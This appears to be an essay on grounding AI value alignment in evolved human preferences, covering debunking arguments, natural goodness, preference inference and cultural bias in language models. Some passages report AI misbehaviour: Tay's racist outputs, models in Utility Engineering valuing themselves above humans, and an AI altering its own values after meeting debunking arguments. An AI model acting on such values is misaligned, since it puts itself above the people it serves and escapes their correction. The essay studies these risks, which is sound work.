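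### From what people prefer to what an AI should do

The philosopher David Hume complained, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. It is easy to argue for evolved values in the same way:

- Most people are disposed to prefer X because of how their species evolved.
- Therefore, an AI should bring X about.

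Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, state a rule that this argument breaks. Let $N_c$ mean that the conclusion is normative (it concerns what ought to be done), $G_c$ that the conclusion rests entirely on the premises, and $N_p$ that at least one premise is normative. Then

$$N_c \wedge G_c \rightarrow N_p$$

Even if few people tell the truth, that doesn't make lying ethical. An argument for making evolved values the target therefore needs a further premise, such as "an AI should bring about whatever evolution disposes most people to prefer". That premise is normative, and it would look doubtful if everyone had an evolved taste for revenge.

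Dearnaley replies that he never tries to cross the gap. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he explains that by "should" he usually means only that humans tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that one should. Elsewhere he means that a strategy would increase someone's inclusive fitness, or that customers would be happier with a given design. In *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), he sets normative questions aside and discusses only likely consequences and practical advice. When a commenter objected that human values can't be equated with the good or the right, he answered that believers in objective moral truth have never agreed on what it is, and that he was talking about good engineering for a customer base that includes all of humanity.

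This is a fair answer to the charge of bad logic. An engineer can design a bridge without proving that people ought to cross rivers. But somebody has to decide whom the bridge is for, and saying that the customers will be happier doesn't settle that. The same reasoning would justify making tools for burglars. Dearnaley wants AI to serve everyone, including people who will never pay for it, and he bases this on an evolved sense of fairness. He could have chosen evolved greed instead, which would favour whoever owns the AI.

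A description of what users want also doesn't settle which of their wants to serve. Nadia's taste for sugar, her love of the Sunday buns and her wish to eat less sugar are all facts about her. Happiness doesn't help designers choose between them, because Tomas was happier after his assistant had replaced his friends with a computer game. Designers who pick the evolved preferences from this list are making a value judgement, so biology can't supply the target by itself. Picking CEV is a value judgement too, so this problem isn't specific to evolved values.

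Dearnaley makes such a judgement when he discusses whether AIs deserve moral consideration. He thinks people naturally sympathise with anything that acts like a person, but that this response is maladaptive towards tools they have built, and could lead to human extinction if the tools were very capable. One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters unconditionally, and suggested storing such AIs safely until society was able to treat them well. Both can appeal to evolved responses, since people evolved to sympathise with others and to want to survive. Dearnaley puts survival first. Most people would probably agree, but the fact that both values evolved is no basis for ranking one above the other.

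### Imitating people or starting from principles

Kim and colleagues consider a designer who adds the premise "machines ought to have our values". They grant that the premise makes the argument valid but call it self-defeating, because people who watch others cheat don't want to have all the values they observe.

They therefore distinguish mimetic alignment, in which an AI imitates what people do, say or choose, from anchored alignment, which ties its behaviour to values that matter for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic AI would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is.

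Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of imitation going wrong. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter and soon produced racist and misogynistic messages, so Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair did better by watching pedestrians and learning to keep to the right. But this worked only because the pedestrians were considerate. On a crowded New York street, the wheelchair might have learned to shove. An AI that imitated people faithfully would also copy their errors of judgement. For example, people judge the same act more harshly if it happens to turn out badly.

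Counting votes doesn't reliably fix this. Kim and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania convention that voted in 1838, by 77 to 45, to deny Black men the vote. An AI that followed the majority would have recommended the same thing.

This is a strong case against learning values from observed behaviour alone. It is weaker against Dearnaley, who wants an AI to find out what people want and why, rather than copy what they do. A man who cheats on his taxes may still prefer a society in which nobody does, including him. But if he also has an evolved inclination to cheat when no one is looking, Dearnaley's definition includes that too, and the AI needs some way to decide which of the two to serve.

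One anchor that Kim and colleagues propose is a principle of generalisation, which requires that a person's reasons for an act still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Whether shops would react like that is a factual question, which the AI could investigate by asking people. Kim and colleagues call this combination of a principle with observed facts "hybrid alignment".

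But the generalisation principle doesn't exclude every bad preference. Someone who helps only people from his own town can consistently accept everyone else doing the same. Kim and colleagues have two further principles, respect for autonomy and maximising utility, and the second might require him to help strangers. But the objection to his favouritism would then come from a principle the designers chose, and it would hold even if everyone had the same favouritism.

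### Favouring one's own group

Favouritism towards one's own group may have evolved just as fairness did. There is good evidence that people form such loyalties easily. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to allocate money to other boys. The boys tended to favour their own group, although they didn't know who was in it. The experiment doesn't show that the bias is inborn, but the boys showed it without being taught loyalty to their new group.

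A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objected that an AI that got its values from evolutionary psychology would probably end up tribal. Dearnaley had said that most humans endorse everyone's right not to be killed. The commenter replied that humans care especially about "my tribe", and that concern for all humanity is a late and strange development that seems obvious only to people like twenty-first-century Californians.

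Dearnaley agreed that this was true of life on the savannah. But in a world of eight billion people, some of them in alliances with nuclear weapons, he thinks it makes sense to define the tribe as the whole species and its pets. He thinks the tendency to see a tribe as one or two hundred people is maladaptive and has been for millennia. The commenter replied that it wasn't that simple, because technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment.

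Dearnaley's reply gives people a good reason to avoid wars that could kill everyone, but not much reason to care about all strangers equally. Two nuclear powers could keep the peace with each other and still ignore a famine in a third country that threatened neither of them. He also bases his argument for the wider tribe on the consequences of modern weapons and the judgement that avoiding extinction matters more than loyalty, rather than on human nature.

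In *Constitutional AI Alignment*, Dearnaley notes that moral circles, the groups whose members give one another significant moral weight, have grown from small alliances of tribes to nations and, for many people now, to most of humanity. Slavery and racism were once widely accepted and now appal most people. He says most people alive today would call this progress, though a cynic could call it mere change. Either way, he thinks wider circles suit a world with global trade and weapons of mass destruction. But he doesn't want the circle to grow indefinitely, because if an ant counted even as much as a dog does now, the interests of ants would outweigh those of humans.

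This history suggests that people can extend their concern far beyond the groups their ancestors lived in. It also suggests that evolved psychology is compatible with slavery, since many societies practised it for centuries and did not differ genetically from those that abolished it. Learning only this shared psychology would not give an AI a reason to prefer abolition.

Dearnaley's rule that everyone counts equally doesn't remove the bias either, if the AI counts what people prefer. Suppose it can send a medicine to only one of two villages. The medicine would save 20 lives in a village of 700 people or 30 lives in a village of 300. Everyone gives a life in their own village a weight of 1 and a life in the other village a weight of $w$. The AI adds up the preferences of all 1,000 villagers:

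$$\text{larger village} = 20\,(700 + 300w), \qquad \text{smaller village} = 30\,(300 + 700w)$$

If $w$ is below 1/3, the larger village gets the medicine and ten more people die. The AI gave every villager's preferences the same weight, but those preferences were biased.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed ignoring "external" preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get. If each villager's preferences counted only when they concerned the villager's own life, the medicine would go to the smaller village. But ignoring all external preferences would also discard a mother's wish for her child to live, which is central to evolved human values. The AI needs to keep that wish and discount the prejudice, even though both have plausible evolutionary explanations.

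### Tastes that no longer suit their surroundings

An evolved preference can do harm because the environment has changed. This mismatch makes it hard to choose a target even when only one person is involved. An AI could serve Nadia's taste for sugar, the taste she would have if evolution had caught up with modern life, or her wish to be healthy.

Dearnaley points out that most people who like sugar and fat also don't want to die. Few of them would thank an AI for helping them eat a diet that gave them a heart attack, even though serving people's tastes as they are is simple.

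The tastes of a better-adapted species could be very different from healthy ones. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and diabetes often does its worst damage after people have had their children. A human mind adapted to the modern world might therefore keep much of its sweet tooth. It would quite possibly be averse to contraception, since people who found the pill disgusting would tend to have larger families. Nadia would not want an AI to serve that aversion on her behalf. Dearnaley specifies that he means the best set of drives that evolution could fit into a human brain, and not fitness itself, but those drives would still be the ones that worked best for reproduction.

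This leaves what people want on reflection. Dearnaley brings back a limited form of CEV as an exception for evolved values that have become maladaptive and have no easy fix. But contraception is also maladaptive in the biological sense, and hardly anyone wants an AI to correct it. The sweet tooth needs correcting because people regret what it does to them. So reflection determines both which evolved preferences need overruling and what should replace them.

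Dearnaley can reply that the capacity to reflect evolved too, and that CEV wrongly treats reflection as the whole answer. He has conceded that calling his proposal an alternative to CEV was a rhetorical oversimplification, but he still thinks evolutionary psychology gives researchers a firmer definition to start from.

That may be right as advice about where to start. But almost everyone can reflect, and people reach different conclusions about sugar, war and God when they do. If the AI follows those conclusions, they are its target, and evolved preferences are the starting point for reflection and some of the evidence used in it. If the AI ignores the conclusions whenever they depart from what evolved, it will keep baking for Nadia after she has asked it to stop.

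### Evolutionary debunking arguments

So far, the evolutionary origin of a value has been at worst irrelevant to whether an AI should serve it. Some philosophers argue that it counts against the value. The most influential version is by Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her opponents are realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or would think about them after reflection. Her argument has these steps:

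1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's judgements about value.
2. If realism is true, the truth about value doesn't depend on those judgements or on any other attitudes.
3. Either selection had nothing to do with that truth, or it was related to it in some way.
4. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our judgements are probably wrong, because only luck could have made them right.
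5. If it was related, the natural explanation is that ancestors who saw the truth left more descendants, and this is a poor scientific hypothesis.
6. So realists can't explain how evolution and the truth about value fit together.

Street supports the first step by comparing common judgements with their opposites. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to repay kindness. Creatures who thought the reverse would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved to live like lions, males might feel that they had reason to kill other males' young, and females might not hold it against them. Street argues that selection shaped basic inclinations, some of which we share with chimpanzees, and that our moral beliefs grew out of these rather than being inherited fully formed. She acknowledges that her argument depends on partly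 speculative evolutionary hypotheses.

For the fourth step, she imagines setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but there is no good reason to expect it to.

The fifth step compares two explanations of why people think they should return favours. On the tracking account, it is true that they should, and recognising this helped our ancestors. On Street's adaptive link account, the thought helped because it got them to return favours, which encouraged others to help them again. Similarly, a Venus flytrap closes on insects because this response helped its ancestors, though the plant makes no judgement about what it should do. Street prefers the second account because it is clearer, explains more, and doesn't need to assume any independent truths about value.

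Richard Joyce reached a related conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). According to Dale and Saad, he argues that moral judgement comes from an inborn capacity that evolved to encourage cooperation. If we can explain all our moral beliefs this way, moral truths play no part in the explanation, and we lose our justification for the beliefs. In an example Dale and Saad adapt from Joyce, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

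Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Let $T$ be the truth of some claim and $B$ the fact that you believe it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(\neg T \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

If the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, the first fraction on the right is 1, so your having the belief is no evidence about baobabs. The debunker thinks selection affected moral beliefs in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because many realists hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it hard to say what $P(B \mid \neg T)$ would mean.

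### Replies to the debunking arguments

One reply is that people have corrected their inherited inclinations by reflecting on them. Street accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people can only assess a value judgement using their other value judgements. If selection distorted all of these judgements, it also distorted the ones people use to check the rest.

Other realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed.

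The philosopher David Enoch has developed another reply, which accepts that our ancestors didn't need to perceive moral truths. It assumes that survival is usually good. Selection gave people attitudes that helped them survive, so those attitudes will often point towards something good, even though goodness played no part in their selection. This explains why evolved attitudes would match moral truths without relying on coincidence, but selection would have led us to judge survival good whether or not it was. Debunkers object that Enoch is assuming what they have questioned. He can answer that nobody could defend the reliability of any basic way of forming beliefs without relying on some beliefs formed in that way.

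Some critics try to show that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents the objection that if evolution rules out independent truths about what we have reason to do, it seems to rule out independent truths about what we have reason to believe as well. Many people could accept that what they should do depends on their attitudes, but it is much stranger to say that whether the evidence supports Street's first premise also depends on them.

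Realists can also make weaker claims. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism does not need a tracking relation, so it escapes the dilemma as Street formulated it but faces another version.

Street herself gives up realism. She favours a kind of view on which a person's reasons for action depend on what that person would value after working through all their attitudes and making them consistent. On this view, evolution can't have led those attitudes away from an independent truth, because there isn't one.

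This is also the easiest reply for Dearnaley, who says he isn't a moral realist and never claims that evolved values are true. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly notes that philosophers dispute whether the moral sense tracks anything real, but that it is at least psychologically real. But Street starts from everything a person cares about, including what they learned from their grandmother as well as their evolved attitudes, and asks what would survive reflection. A designer who relied on her view to defend premise 5 would end up with a target much closer to CEV.

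### What debunking means for alignment

Dale and Saad conclude that anyone who wants to align a powerful AI has to deal with debunking arguments, because the arguments might change which values are the right target, and because an AI might come across them and change its own values. They reach this conclusion without trying to settle whether the arguments succeed.

If the most sweeping argument is right, all our values are wrong and we have no way to correct them, so we can't even guess what an AI should do. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because our belief that it should do so would be just as suspect. But Dale and Saad consider such arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes.

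Narrower arguments matter more in practice. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer claim that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, since selection would not obviously favour concern for everyone. A designer who accepted this would treat an evolutionary explanation of a value as a reason to remove it from the target, whereas Dearnaley thinks such an explanation is what qualifies the value for inclusion. The two could agree completely on how parental love evolved and still disagree about whether an AI should act on it.

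Designers who aim at people's preferences can't avoid the issue, because people may want an AI to take the best evidence into account, including evidence about where their values came from. Debunking could also affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might exclude preferences that come entirely from discredited beliefs about outsiders. They also note that a bias against digital minds could be equally suspect if people have it only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with such minds. That would weaken Dearnaley's case for treating AIs as tools.

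Another danger is that these arguments change the AI's values. Even if its designers remove every mention of them from its training data, a capable system could reconstruct them, or notice the gap and infer that somebody was hiding a good reason to change its values. If designers train it to accept some of the arguments, it may apply them too broadly. An AI that had learned to reject prejudice because it comes from tribal instincts might also stop believing that friends and family matter.

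An AI whose target was evolved preferences as such would be less exposed to this, because it would already know that they evolved and would serve them whether or not they were true. That is an advantage of Dearnaley's definition, but it would be a drawback if one of the arguments was right, because the AI would keep serving a prejudice after its users had recognized it as one.

Dale and Saad think that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because accepting a bad argument could make an otherwise safe AI dangerous, but accepting a good one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They also want people to be able to correct an AI's mistakes. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when a large majority or all of them agreed. In a toy version, three copies of a language model play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender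 of common sense. Researchers show them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because they evolved to, and then ask whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

The value of the proposal depends on how different the members are. If each had a 10% chance of falling for the argument, independently of the others, all three would do so 0.1% of the time. But three copies of one model may share a weakness. If that weakness misled all three in 5% of cases, a unanimous vote would give little protection. Dale and Saad therefore suggest varying the members' design and training data. They also admit that the approach suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway.

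### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), think describing a living thing already involves a standard. Owls see in the dark, so an owl that can't is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. Foot argues that people need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks them for no good reason. Foot and Thompson therefore reject the assumption behind most of this debate, that a description of human nature leaves open what is good for humans.

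These norms aren't statistical, meaning they can't be found by counting what most members of a species do. Thompson uses the example of the mayfly. It is correct to say that mayflies live in such a way that they breed shortly before dying, even though most of them die before they can breed.

The account therefore explains well how a trait can be common but still defective. In some East Asian cities, more than 80% of pupils are short-sighted when they leave school. Human eyes are for seeing distant things as well as near ones, so Foot could say that most of these pupils have defective eyes. Likewise, if nearly everybody cheated a little or distrusted foreigners, she could still call these defects, as long as people need honesty and justice to live well together. On Machery's definition, by contrast, distrust of foreigners would be part of human nature if evolution had made it common.

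If Foot is right, human nature could meet premise 5 without any extra premise about what an AI should do with it. But evolutionary biology makes her norms look like a doubtful guide to ethics. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs and leave more descendants as a result. "Male lions kill their rivals' cubs" seems to describe lions just as well as "wolves hunt in packs" describes wolves. A male that spared the cubs would then be a defective lion. If human males had evolved a similar tendency, the same reasoning would make a kind stepfather defective.

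Foot can reply that her account concerns the part a trait plays in the lives of a species' present members. She distinguishes this from adaptation, which concerns how a trait helped the species' ancestors to reproduce. She also holds that a good human life involves much more than survival and reproduction. For example, she doesn't consider people defective for choosing not to have children. Her view therefore doesn't have to count the kind stepfather as defective either. But critics such as William FitzPatrick have argued that, in biology, organisms' traits serve to spread genes, not to help the organisms live well, so the idea of a good human life has to come from outside biology.

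Evolved values are also a difficult target because they may vary between people. Male side-blotched lizards come in three kinds. One defends a large territory, another guards its mates, and the third sneaks past the others to mate. Each does well when the kind it outcompetes is common. Biologists don't regard the sneaks as failed defenders. If some people cheated for a similar evolutionary reason, biology would give no grounds for calling them defective humans, however much they harmed everyone else.

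Foot's account also leaves a value learner with a question that it couldn't study by observation. It could observe how many people distrust foreigners, and perhaps find out why, but to learn whether the distrust is a defect, it would need to know what it means for human beings to live well. That is much of what its designers had hoped to learn from it.

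## Recovering evolved values from human data

Premise 6 is that an AI can recover the target from the data available to it. Most of those data are records of what people do and text they have written. To find evolved values in them, the AI has to separate what people value from the mistakes they make, and then separate the evolved values from the learned ones. It can't do even the first step without assumptions that go beyond the data.

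### Explaining one choice

At a café, Nadia chooses chocolate cake over a salad, and an AI tries to infer what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse problems like this with two unknowns. Her reward function $R$ gives each option a value to her. Her planner $p$ turns those values into actions, and includes all her reasoning, biases and lapses. If $\pi$ is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then

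$$p(R) = \pi$$

The AI can observe only $\pi$, and Nadia's choice fits very different combinations of $R$ and $p$.

| Who Nadia might be | What the options are worth to her | How she chooses | What a helpful AI would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | Cake 1, salad 0 | She takes whatever she values most | Cake |
| A perfectly irrational salad-lover | Cake 0, salad 1 | She takes whatever she values least | Salad |
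| An impulsive person who values her health | Cake 5 (all for taste), salad 6 (2 for taste, 4 for health) | She counts health at a quarter of its value, so cake scores 5 and salad 3 | Salad, or a reminder of how she will feel tomorrow |

More observations help less than one might expect. If Nadia eats cake, the AI can suppose that she prefers salad and always chooses what she likes least, and it can explain every later meal the same way. A similar problem arises with impulsiveness, although that seems easier to test. If Nadia orders salad for tomorrow but cake for today, she seems to lose her resolve when the cake is in front of her. But she could also be a rational person who likes salad when she orders ahead and cake when she doesn't. That would be a strange taste, but her behaviour doesn't rule it out.

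Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the policy. They assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. Whichever reward function the AI adopts, it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

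The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. This doesn't solve the problem, because a programmer can turn the rational cake-lover into the irrational salad-lover by reversing the rewards and having the planner pick the lowest one. Both versions predict the same behaviour, so no observation favours either. If the AI gives a program of length $K$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the odds in favour of the sensible version are always

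$$\frac{P(p, R \mid \pi)}{P(-p, -R \mid \pi)} = 2^{\,K(-p,-R)\, -\, K(p,R)}$$

If the two reversals make the irrational version 5 bits longer, the odds are 32 to 1 against it. After watching Nadia for a lifetime, the AI would still assign a 3% probability to her wanting the opposite of what she seems to want. In another programming language, the irrational version might be shorter.

Other short explanations are that Nadia has no preferences and just follows a script, or that her only wish is to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of her wants and biases would be longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of their argument. A long account of Nadia's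 wants and biases could still be the shortest way to predict what she does, if her brain contains something like wants and a planner. But that wouldn't help the AI tell her wants from their opposites.

### Adding assumptions

People solve this problem every day. Nadia's sister may see her order the cake and know she will regret it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly. An AI needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be.

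Some of the assumptions are easy to supply. A designer can tell the AI that nobody always does the opposite of what she wants. But that still allows for a person who does so only with food or, if the designer rules that out, only with desserts. Ruling out absurd cases also doesn't settle whether Nadia loves cake or is impulsive, which is what the AI most needs to learn.

Economists have a similar problem even when they assume that people choose sensibly apart from random slips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only differences between the overall values of the options. If $Q(s,a)$ is the overall value of action $a$ in situation $s$, then

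$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Suppose Nadia picks cake over salad 88% of the time. Since $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, her $Q$ for cake is about 2 higher than for salad. But $Q$ combines the pleasure she gets now with what she expects to happen later. She may love cake, or she may wrongly believe this one contains no sugar. Researchers can sometimes separate wants from beliefs by assuming they know the wants. For example, a player serving presumably wants to win the game, so her serves are evidence of what she believes will work, but most assumptions about what a person wants from life are less safe than that one.

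Researchers can also study behaviour in cases where they already know the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting such examples and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For instance, if researchers sent shoppers to find flour, a system could learn what a wrong turn looks like. To learn in the same way when eating dessert is a mistake, the system would need examples from someone who already knew what the people eating it really wanted.

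A more promising assumption is that people get better at pursuing their goals. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that infers someone's preferences by watching her while she is still learning to act well. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and in another, her choices gradually become sensible apart from random slips. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The assumption suits a newcomer to a city, whose later routes to work are better evidence of where she wants to go. It suits Nadia less well, because she may still regret eating cake after thirty years of doing so, and some habits, such as smoking, get harder to resist with repetition.

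### A theory of errors

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests another source for the missing assumption. Dearnaley hopes that evolutionary theory can provide a "theory of errors" that explains when and why people are wrong about what they value. Mismatch would be one cause of error, so the AI should be more suspicious of Nadia's taste for cake than of her pleasure in her sister's company.

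Evolution doesn't rule out creatures that always do the opposite of what they want. Selection acts on what creatures do, so an ancestor like this who wanted to starve would have eaten as well as one who wanted food and acted on it. Singh and colleagues' model of evolved reward functions assumes that creatures pursue their rewards, so it can't be used to prove that they do.

Evidence of what a person values can come from the process that produces their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Both explanations fit her call, but if we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. In a human brain, we would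 first have to find out which activity represents winning. The study of evolved drives could help, because genes build some of the relevant circuits in predictable places.

It is harder to use evolutionary theory to decide between the cake-lover and the impulsive Nadia. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that many biases were sensible in an ancestral range of environments, given the brain's limited capacity for thinking. They reply that working this out seems extremely difficult, and that the idea assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case". Dearnaley can avoid the second objection because his target is what people evolved to want, not fitness. But with that target, as the case of contraception showed, a mismatch between modern and ancestral environments doesn't by itself make Nadia's choice an error.

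A learner can still use evolutionary psychology to predict which human choices are likely to be errors. Suppose that an AI normally assigns a 20% probability that a person would disown a choice on reflection, but assigns 50% when the choice is to eat something sugary. Nadia eats cake and says the next day that she wishes she hadn't, a remark four times as likely if she would disown the choice as if she wouldn't. The AI's probability rises from 50% to 80%, whereas from 20% it would have risen only to 50%. Evolution provides the starting assumption, as in Sarma and Hay's proposal, but the AI is estimating what Nadia would think on reflection, and a designer had to choose that as the test of an error.

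Perhaps evolution also gave people the assumptions they use to interpret one another. If so, an AI could study how people explain each other's behaviour and copy the method. Heyes's work counts against this, since she thinks children learn from their elders how to work out what others are thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. One person's judgements can also change. After Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for a particular answer to a puzzle about risk, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. The AI would therefore have to decide whose interpretations to copy, and from what point in time.

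### What a base model learns from text

Writing contains many of the interpretations that behaviour lacks. People write that they regret eating cake, or that a friend is fooling himself about his girlfriend. This makes text a much richer source for a value learner than a list of purchases.

A base model learns from text by predicting it. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce

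$$-\sum_t \ln q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On average, the best score comes from matching how often the training text continues in each way. So the model approximates the distribution of what people wrote, which is a mixture of many sources:

$$q(x) \approx \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution for one source, such as Victorian novels or Australian parenting forums, and $w_k$ is its share of the training text.

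A culture's share of the training text can affect a model's values more than its population does. In the most recent World Values Surveys that Jackson and Medvedev analysed, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. Suppose Australians wrote 90% of a model's training text on the subject, Pakistanis wrote the rest, and everyone's writing matched their survey answers. Without any indication of the writer's country, the model would favour obedience about 21% of the time (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 49). But Pakistan has about nine times as many people as Australia, so weighting the answers by population would give about 46%. Neither figure measures an evolved preference, because each is an average of two cultures.

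People also don't write about things in proportion to how much they value them. Murder is far more common in novels than in life. Job applicants describe themselves as hard-working, and few parents write that they want their children to live. People may state their evolved preferences less often than most others because they take them for granted.

Evolved preferences affect what people write. If a mother in a story shrugs off her child's death, the other characters will probably find her behaviour shocking, and a model that predicts stories well has to reflect this. But readers may be just as shocked by a breach of a custom that everyone around them follows. How often a value appears in text therefore doesn't show whether it evolved. To find that out, the learner needs the same kinds of evidence needed for any claim about human nature, such as comparisons of unrelated societies.

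### Whose values models express

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whose values language models reflect. The researchers gave World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

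They then compared how closely the model's answers matched each nation's with that nation's cultural distance from the United States. The match tended to be weaker for more distant nations. Across the 49 nations with data, the correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in how well the model matched a country.

The model showed the same bias in a test of how people group things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people from WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When Atari and colleagues asked the model how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal traits rather than family ties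 or social roles, as people in WEIRD societies do.

This is good evidence about the model, which developers have long since replaced, but weaker evidence about text. OpenAI had also trained the model to avoid harmful answers, which may have changed the values it expressed. On some dimensions, the model differed from every national population.

In a later study, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave the survey to five models, including the Chinese model Qwen, and also checked whether the answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. This check is useful because an AI that perfectly matched a country's opinions would also match its prejudices.

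Asking a model to answer like a Pakistani or an Ethiopian may not correct the bias. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that when a model has little information about a culture, it tends to fill the gaps with patterns from the text that dominates its training, much as people fall back on stereotypes of groups they hardly know.

Some researchers doubt that these surveys measure anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values varied widely with question format. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its agreement on others. A single survey is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any particular people's values.

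Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more order. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question both ways round. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen to fit

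$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility 1 higher than $y$ and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also report some alarming values, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

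The models' answers clearly weren't random, but ranking outcomes consistently doesn't necessarily mean ranking them as humans would. If shared evolved values leave many pairs of outcomes unranked, as Dearnaley thinks, a model that ranks almost all of them got much of its ranking from somewhere else. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't express the kind of refusal to trade that Miller describes.

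### Human values without human drives

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values but lack the drives behind them. Living things die unless they maintain themselves, which is why a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Selection has therefore given them internal signals that steer them away from danger before it harms them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Because a language model produces text for other people and gets its goals from their requests, Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

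Heylighen is more optimistic about what models learn from text. People apply many values without being aware of them, so nobody could write a complete list for a programmer. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without specifying that he still wanted to be able to eat. Text reflects many of these values, and models pick them up by learning its patterns. Heylighen thinks the real challenge of alignment is to ensure that models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned.

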